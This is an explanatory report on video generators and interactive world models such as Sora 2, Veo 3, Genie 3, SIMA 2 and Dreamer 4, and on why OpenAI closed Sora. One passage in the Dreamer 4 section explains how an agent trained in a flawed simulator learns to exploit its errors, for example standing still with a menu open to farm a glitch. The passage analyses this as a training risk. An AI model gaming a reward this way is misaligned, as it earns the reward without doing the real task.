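Video generators did best on everyday physics. Sora 2 produced plausible videos for 76 percent of basic physical situations and 64 percent of sports scenes, while Veo 3 did so for 42 and 60 percent, respectively.

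Veo 3 scored 3.67 percent on MMGR's mazes, while Wiedemer and colleagues found that it solved 78 percent of 5 by 5 mazes when given ten attempts. MMGR's mazes go up to 13 by 13, and the generator also has to leave the walls unchanged. Veo 3 can evidently solve some small mazes, but it doesn't solve mazes reliably.

Comparing image and video generators is somewhat unfair to the video generators, because they can lose marks for mistakes along the way, while an image generator needs to get only one final picture right. In mathematics, Nano Banana Pro scored about the same as Google's Gemini language models did in text, at 71 and 74 percent. It probably worked out the answers much as a language model would and then drew them, so its score is poor evidence that a model learns mathematics from drawing.

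The physics scores need even more caution. There were only 25 examples of each kind, so if each counted once, Sora 2's true success rate on basic situations could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the videos and agreed with human judges on only 65 percent of the Veo 3 physics videos the humans checked.

The problem can be worse for navigation. Gemini passed 85 percent of Nano Banana Pro's routes through cutaway models of buildings, but human judges agreed with those verdicts only 22 percent of the time. If each verdict was a simple pass or fail, and the sample the judges checked was typical, they would have passed at most 37 percent of the routes. The maze and Sudoku scores are much more reliable because programs checked the answers.

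Cai and colleagues conclude that generators are better at making each part of a scene look right than at keeping track of the whole problem. The maze and Sudoku failures fit this conclusion, since a generator would redraw a wall or change a given digit and the picture would still look like a maze or a Sudoku. Cai and colleagues suggest training generators to preserve the state of a task and follow its rules, rather than only to produce realistic output.

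### The simulator claim two years later

OpenAI was right that larger models trained on more video would get better at showing the physical world. Sora 2 renders many sports scenes plausibly, and Veo 3 can do things Veo 2 couldn't. It is much less certain that these models are becoming simulators, which have to give the right result when conditions change, even to conditions nobody has filmed.

*World Models*, the survey from June 2026, concludes that current generators have learned patterns of physical behaviour, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but don't enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether training on ordinary video can ever be enough, or whether a model also needs to act in the world and observe the results. One proposed remedy is to combine a generator with a conventional physics engine, which would ensure that motion follows physical laws while the generator supplies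 the appearance.

That remedy would give up part of OpenAI's original argument, that physical behaviour would emerge from scale without anyone building it in, but it might still produce a useful simulator. People don't reliably imagine physics correctly either, and rough predictions are often good enough to decide where to put a hand. A generator can therefore help an AI system act without simulating physics perfectly, but someone has to measure whether its errors matter for the task, as researchers now do with interactive worlds for training robots.

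### Turning an image generator into a vision system

A generator might understand a scene better than its videos suggest but lack a way to answer questions about it. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) tested this by giving Nano Banana Pro a small amount of extra training, in which it answered questions about pictures with other pictures. For example, it might mark every pixel of a dog in one colour, or use colours to show how far away each part of a room is. The researchers called the resulting model Vision Banana.

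The researchers report that Vision Banana beat SAM 3, a model specialised for outlining objects, on several tests, and beat Depth Anything 3, a specialised 3D model, at estimating distances. It was still about as good as Nano Banana Pro at making pictures, winning 47.8 percent of comparisons in one test of image editing. Because the extra training was light and mainly taught the model how to format its answers, they argue that Nano Banana Pro already had the visual knowledge. They propose that learning to generate images could play the same basic role in vision that learning to predict text plays in language.

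Vision Banana beat leading specialised systems, which is much stronger evidence for analysis by synthesis than Image GPT provided. It also suggests that Wiedemer and colleagues were right to expect that Veo 3, which they tested with instructions alone, would do better with further training.

But the experiment doesn't show that the knowledge came from learning to generate images. Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, a model that had already learned to understand pictures, so much of Vision Banana's skill may come from that earlier training. Giving the same extra training to a version that had never learned to generate images would help settle this.

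The tasks also suit a generator unusually well because an outline and a map of distances are both pictures. Good results on these tasks show detailed perception rather than general reasoning.

### Why has video taught models less than text?

Language models learned to write software and solve mathematical problems largely by predicting text. Models that predict video have had access to an enormous record of the physical world but have developed no comparable abilities. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offers an explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He argues that language models may have learned by copying people, in what he calls an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", rather than by learning about the world as people do.

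The title refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Levine compares text to a shadow of human thought. A mathematician who writes a proof has already done the difficult work of choosing the concepts and steps, and a model that predicts the next line has to imitate that work. Footage of a river contains no record of such choices, so a model that learns from it has to discover for itself which features of the scene matter. Levine argues that nobody has yet found the method by which people learn to do this.

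LeCun blames the learning method more than video itself. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), a published conversation, he says he had focused on video because he believed a system that could learn from it could learn everything, but it turned out to be much harder to learn from than text. If the method is the main obstacle, a better one, such as his joint-embedding prediction, should produce broad abilities from the same footage. V-JEPA 2 is only a partial success by this standard, because it needed a language model to answer questions about videos. Levine could accept this, since he also thinks the right learning method is missing.

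Shane Gu, one of the researchers on the Veo 3 study, offers a more direct challenge. In slides for a Stanford course, Gu (2026) equates prediction with understanding, arguing that the best way to predict something is to find the process that produces it. He cites Veo 3 as evidence that predicting video and sound yields physical and emotional understanding. But the same slides equate understanding with success in conditions unlike those in training, where the models that Kang and colleagues tested failed. By that standard, a video generator can predict familiar scenes almost perfectly and still understand very little.

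This doesn't cleanly separate video models from language models. Kang and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models also relied on similar examples when they did arithmetic. If both kinds of model imitate what they have seen, the difference between them may lie mostly in what they imitate, as Levine argues.

The developers of Sora 2 accept part of his argument. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, they say that video contains less intelligence per bit than text but that there is vastly more of it, and team leader Bill Peebles doesn't expect it to run out soon. More footage would cover more situations, which helped in the experiments with falling objects, but it wouldn't necessarily record more reasoning. For example, a model trained on a million hours of traffic footage may learn a great deal about how cars move but almost nothing about how an engineer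 designs a junction.

Meta's researchers use Plato's cave to argue for training on more than text. According to The Decoder's article on *Beyond Language Modeling*, they regard text as a compressed version of reality that has lost information, so language models describe the shadows without having seen the objects. The two uses of the story are compatible, because text can contain a great deal about how people think and still leave out how a cup tilts in someone's hand.

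One weakness of Levine's explanation is that most comparisons favour text. People usually test general intelligence by asking questions in words, which a video generator has no natural way to answer. Vision Banana shows that a little training in how to answer can reveal visual abilities a model already had. Some of the gap between video and text may therefore come from the tests, at least for perception. The video generators in MMGR also solved no Sudoku puzzles, but the tests are a much less convincing explanation for that failure, because the rules are simple and a picture is a good way to give the answer.

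Researchers could better judge Levine's explanation by training models on different kinds of video. Footage of people solving problems, with the speech and writing left in, contains more traces of human thought than footage of weather and traffic. If Levine is right, a model trained on the first kind should improve more at reasoning than one trained on an equal amount of the second. Equal gains would count against his explanation. His explanation also implies that a lab that mainly wants better reasoning should look first for more records of people reasoning, and use video for what people rarely write down, such as how to tilt a sofa to get it round a corner.

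## Genie 3 and generated worlds for training agents and robots

A video of people moving a sofa doesn't show what would have happened if they had tilted it the other way, which a robot learning by trial and error needs to find out. Interactive generators are meant to show the results of different actions. A person or an AI agent presses a key, the generator produces the next frame, and the process repeats. If the generated worlds were accurate enough, agents could practise in them instead of in hand-built games or on real robots.

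An ordinary video generator receives a description and produces a whole clip. An interactive generator has to produce each frame before it knows what the user will do next:

$$x_{t+1}\sim p_\theta\left(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the user's action at that time. Learning this seems to require footage with a record of every action, which most internet video lacks.

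### How Genie inferred the controls

Google DeepMind's first Genie model inferred players' actions from gameplay videos that did not show which buttons they pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of internet video from hundreds of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a two-dimensional scene.

During training, one network takes the frames so far and the next frame and summarizes the change as one of eight codes. A second network has to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the codes. Each code carries at most three bits, far too little to describe a picture, so it has to capture whatever matters most in the next frame that the second network can't predict from the earlier ones. In a platform game, that is usually the player's action.

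A third network learns to predict the next frame from the past frames and the code. After training, the player chooses the code, a number from 0 to 7, in place of the first network. The player has to discover what each number does, but its effect is much the same in every scene. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. The method also worked on footage of robot arms, where particular codes consistently moved the arm down, up or left.

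Bruce and colleagues then used the codes to train an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. They labelled recordings of expert play with the codes and trained the agent to predict them. With as few as 200 expert samples that included the real actions, they could translate the codes into button presses, and the agent did as well as one trained on the real actions throughout. This shows that the inferred actions are useful, but the agent was trained on recordings of the real game, not in a generated one.

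Agents would have had difficulty practicing in Genie itself because it produced about one frame per second and kept only 16 frames in memory, or 1.6 seconds of play at the speed of its training videos.

### Genie 3

Genie 2 generated worlds at up to 360p and allowed a small set of actions for about 10 to 20 seconds, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Genie 3 generates a world from a written description at 720p and 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in DeepMind's announcement, *Genie 3*, that the model's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back up to one minute. That is about 1,440 frames, compared with 16 for the first Genie.

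A user can turn away from a group of trees, turn back and find them unchanged, although Genie 3 stores no 3D map of the scene. The user can also change the world with a written instruction, for example to make it rain or add a new character. Developers could use such changes to test how an agent reacts to surprises.

The agent's own actions are much more limited. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Genie 3's controls as camera movement and one general "interact" button. An agent can therefore practise walking to a kitchen table but not turning its wrist to grip a cup by the handle. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also acknowledge that Genie 3 struggles to simulate several independent agents, can't reproduce real places exactly, and runs for minutes rather than hours.

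### SIMA 2 practises in generated cities

SIMA 2 is DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds. It is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller multimodal models, that takes the screen image as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) trained it in video games and simple research environments, mostly on recordings of people playing. When the team put it into realistic worlds generated by Genie 3, it could already reach many of the places and objects it was told to find.

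The team then had SIMA 2 practise tasks in generated urban settings, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A separate Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It had not practised in generated natural settings, but its scores also rose on most tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

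This is direct evidence that an agent can learn something in Genie 3 and use it in a different kind of scene. But the SIMA Team calls the result preliminary, and the tasks were mainly about navigation. The new scenes also came from Genie 3, and a Gemini model scored the attempts, so some of the gain could come from learning how Genie 3 behaves or which behavior the Gemini model scores highly. A test in an ordinary game or on a robot would rule out the first explanation.

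The same training method also worked without a generated world. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, the agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After practising on them, it succeeded on all of them. Genie 3 adds an almost unlimited supply of new places to practise. Researchers could measure how much that variety helps by comparing practice in generated worlds with the same amount of practice in a few ordinary games.

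### Dreamer 4 practises in its own model of Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which their agent, Dreamer 4, practised in a learned simulation of Minecraft and then had to find a diamond in the real game. To find one, players gather materials and make better and better tools, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. Its only data was 2,541 hours of recordings of other people's play, with their actions.

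Dreamer 4 first learned to compress each frame into a short internal representation and to predict how that representation would change after each action. It then learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions. From a moment in the recordings, the agent chose an action, the model predicted the result, and another part of the network estimated the reward. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected.

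Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 for 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Practice inside the model worked better than imitation alone, especially on the hardest steps. This meets the main test for this route from generation to general AI, because practice in a learned world improved performance in the real one. However, the real world here was a single video game, and the model had learned from thousands of hours of it.

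The experiment also offers evidence about what developers should build a robot controller from. They can start with a vision-language model, which can already recognize a cup and follow instructions, or with a video model, which has learned how scenes change. Hafner and colleagues built a Minecraft controller from Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes. Dreamer 4 made one in 29 percent, but it had also practiced. In the fairer comparison, where both controllers only imitated, the one built on the video model still did better.

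Hafner and colleagues conclude that predicting video teaches a model things that help it make decisions. That is plausible, but their video model had trained on all the Minecraft recordings, while the Gemma 3 controller trained only on the parts that showed relevant tasks. The extra footage could explain some of the difference between their results. The Gemma 3 controller also beat one trained from scratch, so general visual and language knowledge helped too. A mouse and keyboard are much simpler to control than a robot hand, so the result may not carry over to robots.

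Another of their findings matters more for robotics, where recordings of actions are scarce. They trained the model on all the Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure of how accurately its predictions followed the actions, the model improved 85 percent as much as it did when given all the actions, and on another it improved just as much. A robot's world model might therefore learn mostly from ordinary video and need relatively few recordings from the robot itself.

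### How small errors become large ones

An interactive generator builds each frame on frames it has already generated, so its mistakes feed into later predictions. Suppose each frame has a probability $\epsilon$ of introducing an error that ruins the run, and the errors are independent. The chance that a run of $n$ frames stays usable is

$$P=(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and the video runs at 24 frames per second, an eight-second run stays usable 83 percent of the time and a one-minute run 24 percent. Real errors aren't independent, and a good model can recover from some of them. Still, a generator that looks almost perfect for a few seconds can be useless for a long task.

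Hafner and colleagues asked a person to attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall, in versions of Minecraft generated by several AI models. The person completed 14 tasks in the version generated by the team's own model, Dreamer 4, and five in the one generated by the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added a large structure that nobody had built. To make Dreamer 4 more stable, the team slightly corrupted the past frames it received, so that it learned to cope with small flaws in its own output. It could still use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into something else.

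Training an agent in the generated world adds a further problem, because the agent searches for whatever earns the most reward. If $J(\pi)$ is how well a strategy $\pi$ works in reality and $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error, the agent sees only the sum:

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+e(\pi)$$

When the agent picks the strategy with the highest $\hat J$, it tends to pick one whose $\hat J$ is too high. An agent in a flawed Minecraft model might discover that a stick in its inventory sometimes turns into a diamond if it keeps the menu open. It would then learn to stand still with the menu open, which would earn nothing in the real game. Even a rare error can do a lot of damage, because training favors strategies that exploit it.

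Dreamer 4's training included two precautions that should reduce this risk. It penalised the agent for straying too far from the behaviour in the recordings, although this also discourages good strategies that no human player tried. It also trained the world model on a representative sample of play instead of extra examples of success, because a model trained on too many successes may predict success too often. The final test took place in the real game, so mistakes in the model could not have inflated the reported scores.

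### Testing robots in a Veo simulator

Testing a finished robot controller in a generated world is less risky than training one there, because the controller can't have learned the simulator's mistakes. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a version of Veo 2 adapted for such tests by further training on robot recordings. It takes a picture of a scene and a planned sequence of robot movements, and generates the video that the robot's four cameras would record.

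The team compared simulated and real results for eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into a lunch bag. The team varied the objects and wording to make 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight controllers accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones.

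The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. It used Nano Banana to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best controller, the correlation between simulated and real success across these kinds of change was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would affect success least and a new target object most.

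To measure mistakes in ranking, the team used a score called mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;\left|R_i-R_j\right|\,v_{ij}$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate in condition $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts conditions $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The score here was 0.06, so when the simulator got the order wrong, the real success rates were close together. But the correlation of 0.86 is based on only a handful of conditions for one controller, so it is a very uncertain estimate of how well the method would work elsewhere.

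Simulated success rates were also lower than real ones, so the simulator can help a developer choose between two controllers but can't be used to predict how often the chosen one will fail on a real robot. It simulated contact with small objects especially poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If developers repeatedly chose whichever controller scored best in the simulator, they might also start to favor controllers that benefit from the simulator's errors, much as an agent trained in it would learn to exploit them.

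Safety testing may be the best use of this simulator, because a single realistic failure is worth knowing about even if the simulator can't measure how common it is. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still on it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

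### Waymo's rare events

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has adapted Genie 3 to simulate driving. Waymo (2026) says its World Model generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The simulated scenarios include tornadoes and an encounter with an elephant, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo is using these simulations to train its driving technology on rare situations.

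A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews said that traditional driving simulators depend on data collected on the road, while the new model can simulate situations the company's cars have never encountered. Waymo credits this ability to what Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. This is a good commercial reason to build on a general video generator, since no taxi fleet will encounter rare things, such as elephants, often enough to learn about them.

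A video generator is also most likely to be wrong about rare events, as the earlier experiments with moving balls suggest. A generated elephant may look real but move like a lorry. That might not matter if the car only has to notice an obstacle and stop, but it would matter a great deal if the car had to predict which way the animal would turn. Waymo can check some of this against recorded events. One of its demonstrations begins with a real encounter with a car driving the wrong way, then continues with generated images.

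### Are the pictures necessary?

The Dreamer 4 agent practised without images, choosing its actions from the model's predicted internal representations. Hafner and colleagues turned these representations into video only so that people could look at them. V-JEPA 2's robot controller, described earlier, also planned without generating images.

Pictures did help Dreamer 4 learn those representations, because the part that compresses each frame learned by reconstructing hidden patches of the image. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes the previous version of Dreamer, reports an experiment that stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward signal from shaping the model's representations. The agent depended mostly on reconstruction. This suggests that pixel prediction is useful for training agents, at least compared with learning from rewards alone,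 but it doesn't show that joint-embedding prediction would have worked less well.

SIMA 2 and the Gemini robot controllers are separate from the world model and take in camera or screen images, so a simulator for them has to generate images. People also need images to judge whether a robot has put the grapes in the right compartment. Generating pixels is therefore most valuable for testing existing agents, and least necessary when the agent and the world model are parts of one network.

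### Does general AI need generated worlds?

DeepMind thinks world models matter far beyond robotics. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call them "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", because they could give agents an unlimited range of environments to learn in. The SIMA Team, which includes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, argues in its paper that models trained on fixed collections of text and images learn passively and never find out what their own actions would do. They can summarise legal documents but struggle with physical jobs such as clearing a dinner table. The team argues that an agent needs to act and learn from the consequences, and that generated worlds could let it keep doing so indefinitely.

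The argument against needing generated worlds is that an AI system could automate a great deal of intellectual work without them. A coding agent can already learn the consequences of its actions by running its program and reading the error message. That feedback is fast and exact and takes little compute, so a generated world would be a poor substitute. The same is true of mathematics when a computer can check the proof. A company that wants to automate software and research first therefore has little reason to wait for a simulator of physical environments.

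The SIMA Team's own results suggest that the two kinds of ability are largely separate in current models. Without training on game actions, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 percent of the tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 percent, although these are models that can write code and answer science questions. Learning to act in games then made SIMA 2 worse at such work. These are its changes in score relative to the original Gemini model:

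| Test | After imitation training | After further practice in games |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team describes these losses as modest, which seems to understate a fall of almost a fifth in science. The losses don't show that learning to act is bad for reasoning in general, since specialised training often makes a model forget other things, and a larger model trained on both from the start might avoid this. The practice in the table also took place in ordinary training environments, not in Genie 3. But these results show no sign that experience of acting in a 3D world makes a model better at mathematics or science.

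Agents benefit more clearly from knowledge learned from text and images than from generated worlds, for which the evidence comes from navigation and Minecraft. Gemini's knowledge made SIMA 2 more capable by letting it understand that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" is red and follow instructions in languages its game training had not included.

Whether DeepMind is right therefore depends partly on what general AI has to do. A system that can clear any dinner table must learn to predict what happens when it pushes a plate, and generated worlds are a promising place to practise. Laboratory science only partly requires physical skill. An AI system can design an experiment in text and ask a person to carry it out, but a robot that did the work itself would have to handle glassware without breaking it. A generated laboratory might help it practise that, but a video model that has learned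 what chemistry looks like can't be relied on to predict the result of a new reaction.

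## Why OpenAI built Sora and closed it

Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's Sora team, hoped that a video generator would eventually predict the results of laboratory experiments well enough to replace some of them. In March 2026, less than six months after launching the Sora 2 app, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. It kept some of the research but decided that its chips were better used for language models.

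A company might pay for a video generator as research towards simulating the world, as a consumer product, or as technology to license. OpenAI cited the research purpose from the start and added the consumer product later. Reports that it might license Sora appeared only after it closed Sora.

### From research preview to social app

When OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, only a small group of outside safety testers, artists and film-makers could use it. OpenAI's stated reason for building it was the claim, discussed earlier, about simulating the physical world.

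OpenAI gave much the same reason in December 2024, when it released a faster version to paying ChatGPT users. Its *Sora is here* (2024) also described Sora as a step towards models that can interact with the physical world. But OpenAI had lost its lead because of the long delay. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app*, the rest of the field had largely moved on by then, and many of the later generators from Runway, Luma, Kling and others made better video and included sound.

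The Sora app grew out of work on images. Its product staff told Sequoia Capital that they had built many prototypes of social apps, most of them quite bad. Then they noticed colleagues altering one another's pictures with an unreleased image generator. One person would make a picture of a duck, the next would put the duck on somebody's head, and a third would turn everything upside down. The team began building a video version around 4 July 2025 and launched it on 30 September. Its most important feature was the "cameo", which let users put themselves and their friends into videos. Once the test version had cameos, staff made almost nothing else.

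OpenAI gave both research and product reasons for the launch. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), it said that systems that simulate the world better would be critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the launch to a "ChatGPT for creativity" moment, according to Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*. Peebles also wanted people to get used to the technology gradually, because he expected that digital copies of them would one day do tasks in simulated worlds and report back.

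Peebles compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, and thought the model needed one more jump of that kind before it could help scientists. He guessed that its first discovery would be in classical physics, perhaps a better theory of turbulence. He thought video would be a poor way to learn quantum mechanics, because there is no footage of it.

None of this required an app for making videos of one's friends, and entertaining users sometimes conflicted with teaching the model about the world. Peebles said the team chose some of its training data to make the model fun. People love generating anime, for example, but a model learns little about aerodynamics from a flying cartoon dragon. He thought simplified drawings might still help a model learn some things about the world, and called this an open scientific question.

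A video app can help research by earning money or showing developers where the model fails. But every clip made for a user takes computing time that could have gone into training a better model.

### The Disney agreement

On 11 December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users put more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters in their videos. The agreement excluded actors' voices and likenesses. According to the announcement, published by Bizcommunity as *AI to unlock new possibilities in imaginative storytelling*, Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants to buy more shares, and become a major customer for its language models and other tools.

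The licensing agreement isn't evidence that Sora could earn licensing income, because Disney was licensing its characters to OpenAI. Disney's $1 billion would have bought shares, so it was funding rather than revenue. Much of what Disney planned to buy as a customer, such as ChatGPT for its employees, didn't depend on Sora. Jacobs describes the arrangement as revenue-sharing in *Disney strikes $1 billion deal with OpenAI*, and the Sora team had already said it wanted to pay rights holders whose characters people used. OpenAI might therefore have owed Disney part of whatever Sora earned.

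The agreement also wouldn't have helped research much, since Jacobs reports that it didn't let OpenAI train on Disney's films. It would mainly have helped the app, by adding famous characters and removing one possible source of lawsuits.

The announcement made Disney's agreement with OpenAI subject to final contracts and board approval. In late January, *Disney–OpenAI's Sora Deal* (Boult, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the terms, still discussed what would happen if it went through. Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, expected Sora videos on the Disney+ streaming service by the end of September 2026, according to Championat's *Официальные ИИ-ролики с героями Disney начнут выходить в сентябре*. But Disney learned of Sora's closure less than an hour before the public did, and the agreement ended with the app, according to ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining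 usage* (2026).

### Users and costs

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, without giving a specific reason. The app stopped working on 26 April, and on 24 September OpenAI closed the interface that let developers build on Sora.

Most of the public figures on Sora come from a Wall Street Journal investigation that other outlets summarised, so agreement between those outlets isn't independent confirmation. According to ARY News's summary, Sora peaked at about a million users worldwide, then fell below 500,000, and cost roughly $1 million a day to run. ITC.ua's *OpenAI теряла на Sora по $1 млн в день* adds that the app reached 6.1 million downloads in November 2025.

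Neither outlet explains how the Journal arrived at the cost, or whether "users" means people who opened the app in a day, a week or a month. If it means a month, most people who downloaded Sora had probably stopped using it by the time the app reached its peak.

The reports also give no revenue for Sora. The $1 million a day is a cost, although ITC.ua's headline calls it a loss. The loss would be smaller by whatever Sora earned, which may not have been much, since the app was free when the team spoke to Sequoia Capital. Peebles said that users would probably have to pay for more access later because video takes more computing than any other medium.

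At $1 million a day, running Sora would have cost OpenAI about $90 million a quarter, a few percent at most of the many billions it was losing each quarter. That is a smaller share than Futurism implies when it suggests that Sora was probably a big part of those losses. Training future versions would have cost extra, but there is no public estimate of how much.

ARY News and Futurism also interpret the same investigation differently. ARY News calls Sora a financial drain with low usage. Futurism says OpenAI closed it to free chips for coding and business products that would use a coming language model, code-named Spud, rather than because of the bills. Sora accounted for a small share of OpenAI's losses, which fits Futurism's version better. OpenAI can raise billions of dollars but may still be unable to get more chips quickly.

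### What one clip could have produced as text

The cost of a clip gives a rough idea of what OpenAI gave up by making it. If Sora costs $C$ a day to run and makes $N$ clips, and one token of text costs $p$, then the money spent on one clip would buy this many tokens:

$$T=\frac{C}{N\,p}$$

Soon after the launch, the team told Sequoia Capital that users were making almost seven million clips a day. At $1 million a day, that is about 14 cents per clip. For text, *OpenAI представила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives prices of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship.

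The number of clips had probably fallen by the time the Journal reported the cost, so the table also shows two lower figures, which are assumptions.

| Clips per day | Cost per clip | Output from GPT-6.2 Sol | Output from GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | $0.14 | 14,300 tokens | 3,600 tokens |
| 3.5 million | $0.29 | 28,600 tokens | 7,100 tokens |
| 1 million | $1.00 | 100,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |

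Text that Sol reads also costs $2 per million tokens. For the price of a 14-cent clip, a programmer could have it read 20,000 tokens of code and write about 10,000 tokens of reasoning and corrections.

This comparison is rough. The text prices date from November 2026, after Sora had closed, and include any profit OpenAI makes on each token, so the chips used to make one clip could probably produce more text than the table shows.

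Still, 14 cents' worth of text is not obviously more valuable than a video that makes someone's friends laugh. The stronger argument for text is that customers were paying for it. If OpenAI had more paying customers than it could serve, each free clip cost it a sale. That loss could have been worthwhile if Sora attracted subscribers or advanced research, but its audience was shrinking, so it was unlikely to attract subscribers, and the research didn't need the app.

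### Brockman's argument

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended closing Sora in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He said that OpenAI had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and didn't have enough computing power even for those. He said Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT reasoning models, and that sustaining both branches is very hard with limited computing power. OpenAI chose the GPT branch because he believes it will lead to AGI. It could keep image generation because that is built on the GPT architecture.

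The shortage of computing is the most believable part of this. Futurism reports that an OpenAI spokesperson gave the Journal a similar explanation. Constantin (2026) also says in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Sora used too much compute. But which product to close in a shortage depends on how much compute each one needs and what OpenAI gets in return, and OpenAI hasn't published those figures.

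Brockman is right that Sora and GPT work differently, since GPT is autoregressive and Sora is a diffusion model. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that generating a whole clip at once solved a serious problem with earlier generators, whose videos got worse as they went on. But Sora was a second kind of model that needed its own training runs and research, and it gained little when GPT improved.

Keeping the branches apart was partly OpenAI's choice, though. Other researchers have combined the two methods in unified models, so OpenAI could have tried to bring video into GPT. It isn't clear that this would have been worthwhile, because learning to generate images did little to improve a model's language skills in Meta's pretraining experiments, and a combined model would still have needed a lot of computing power to produce video.

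Brockman's claim about AGI is much weaker. He says OpenAI has "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go. His evidence is the story of a physicist who gave a model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. This is impressive, but solving one physics problem doesn't show that the same kind of model can learn to do everything else.

The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* lists several researchers who disagree with Brockman. LeCun thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expects AGI to need further breakthroughs as well as larger models. François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and rates current language models very low by that measure. On Brockman's side, Adam Brown of DeepMind compares next-token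 prediction to evolution, a simple rule that has produced great complexity when repeated on a huge scale.

But even if Brockman is wrong about text, OpenAI may not have needed Sora. Chollet's objection is about how efficiently a model learns, which generating video doesn't obviously improve. LeCun wants world models but thinks predicting pixels is the wrong way to build them.

Brockman also doesn't need the claim about AGI to justify closing the app. It would be enough if the chips were more useful for GPT than for Sora, even if GPT never became generally intelligent. He also made a more modest prediction, that much better models were coming within the year, and this one has held up. *OpenAI представила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 points on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, while its predecessor from September scored about 57.

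There is no way to tell how much Sora's chips contributed to that. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, although Google kept working on video generation. Google may have had enough computing power for both, which would show only that a less constrained company doesn't have to choose between them.

Brockman says OpenAI kept image generation because it had become very popular in ChatGPT, and that the company can continue it because it shares its underlying technology with GPT. A shared architecture makes a product cheaper to maintain, since improvements to GPT can carry over. But popularity must matter too, because OpenAI would have little reason to keep an image generator nobody used. A single picture should also take less computing than a clip with many frames, whatever the architecture.

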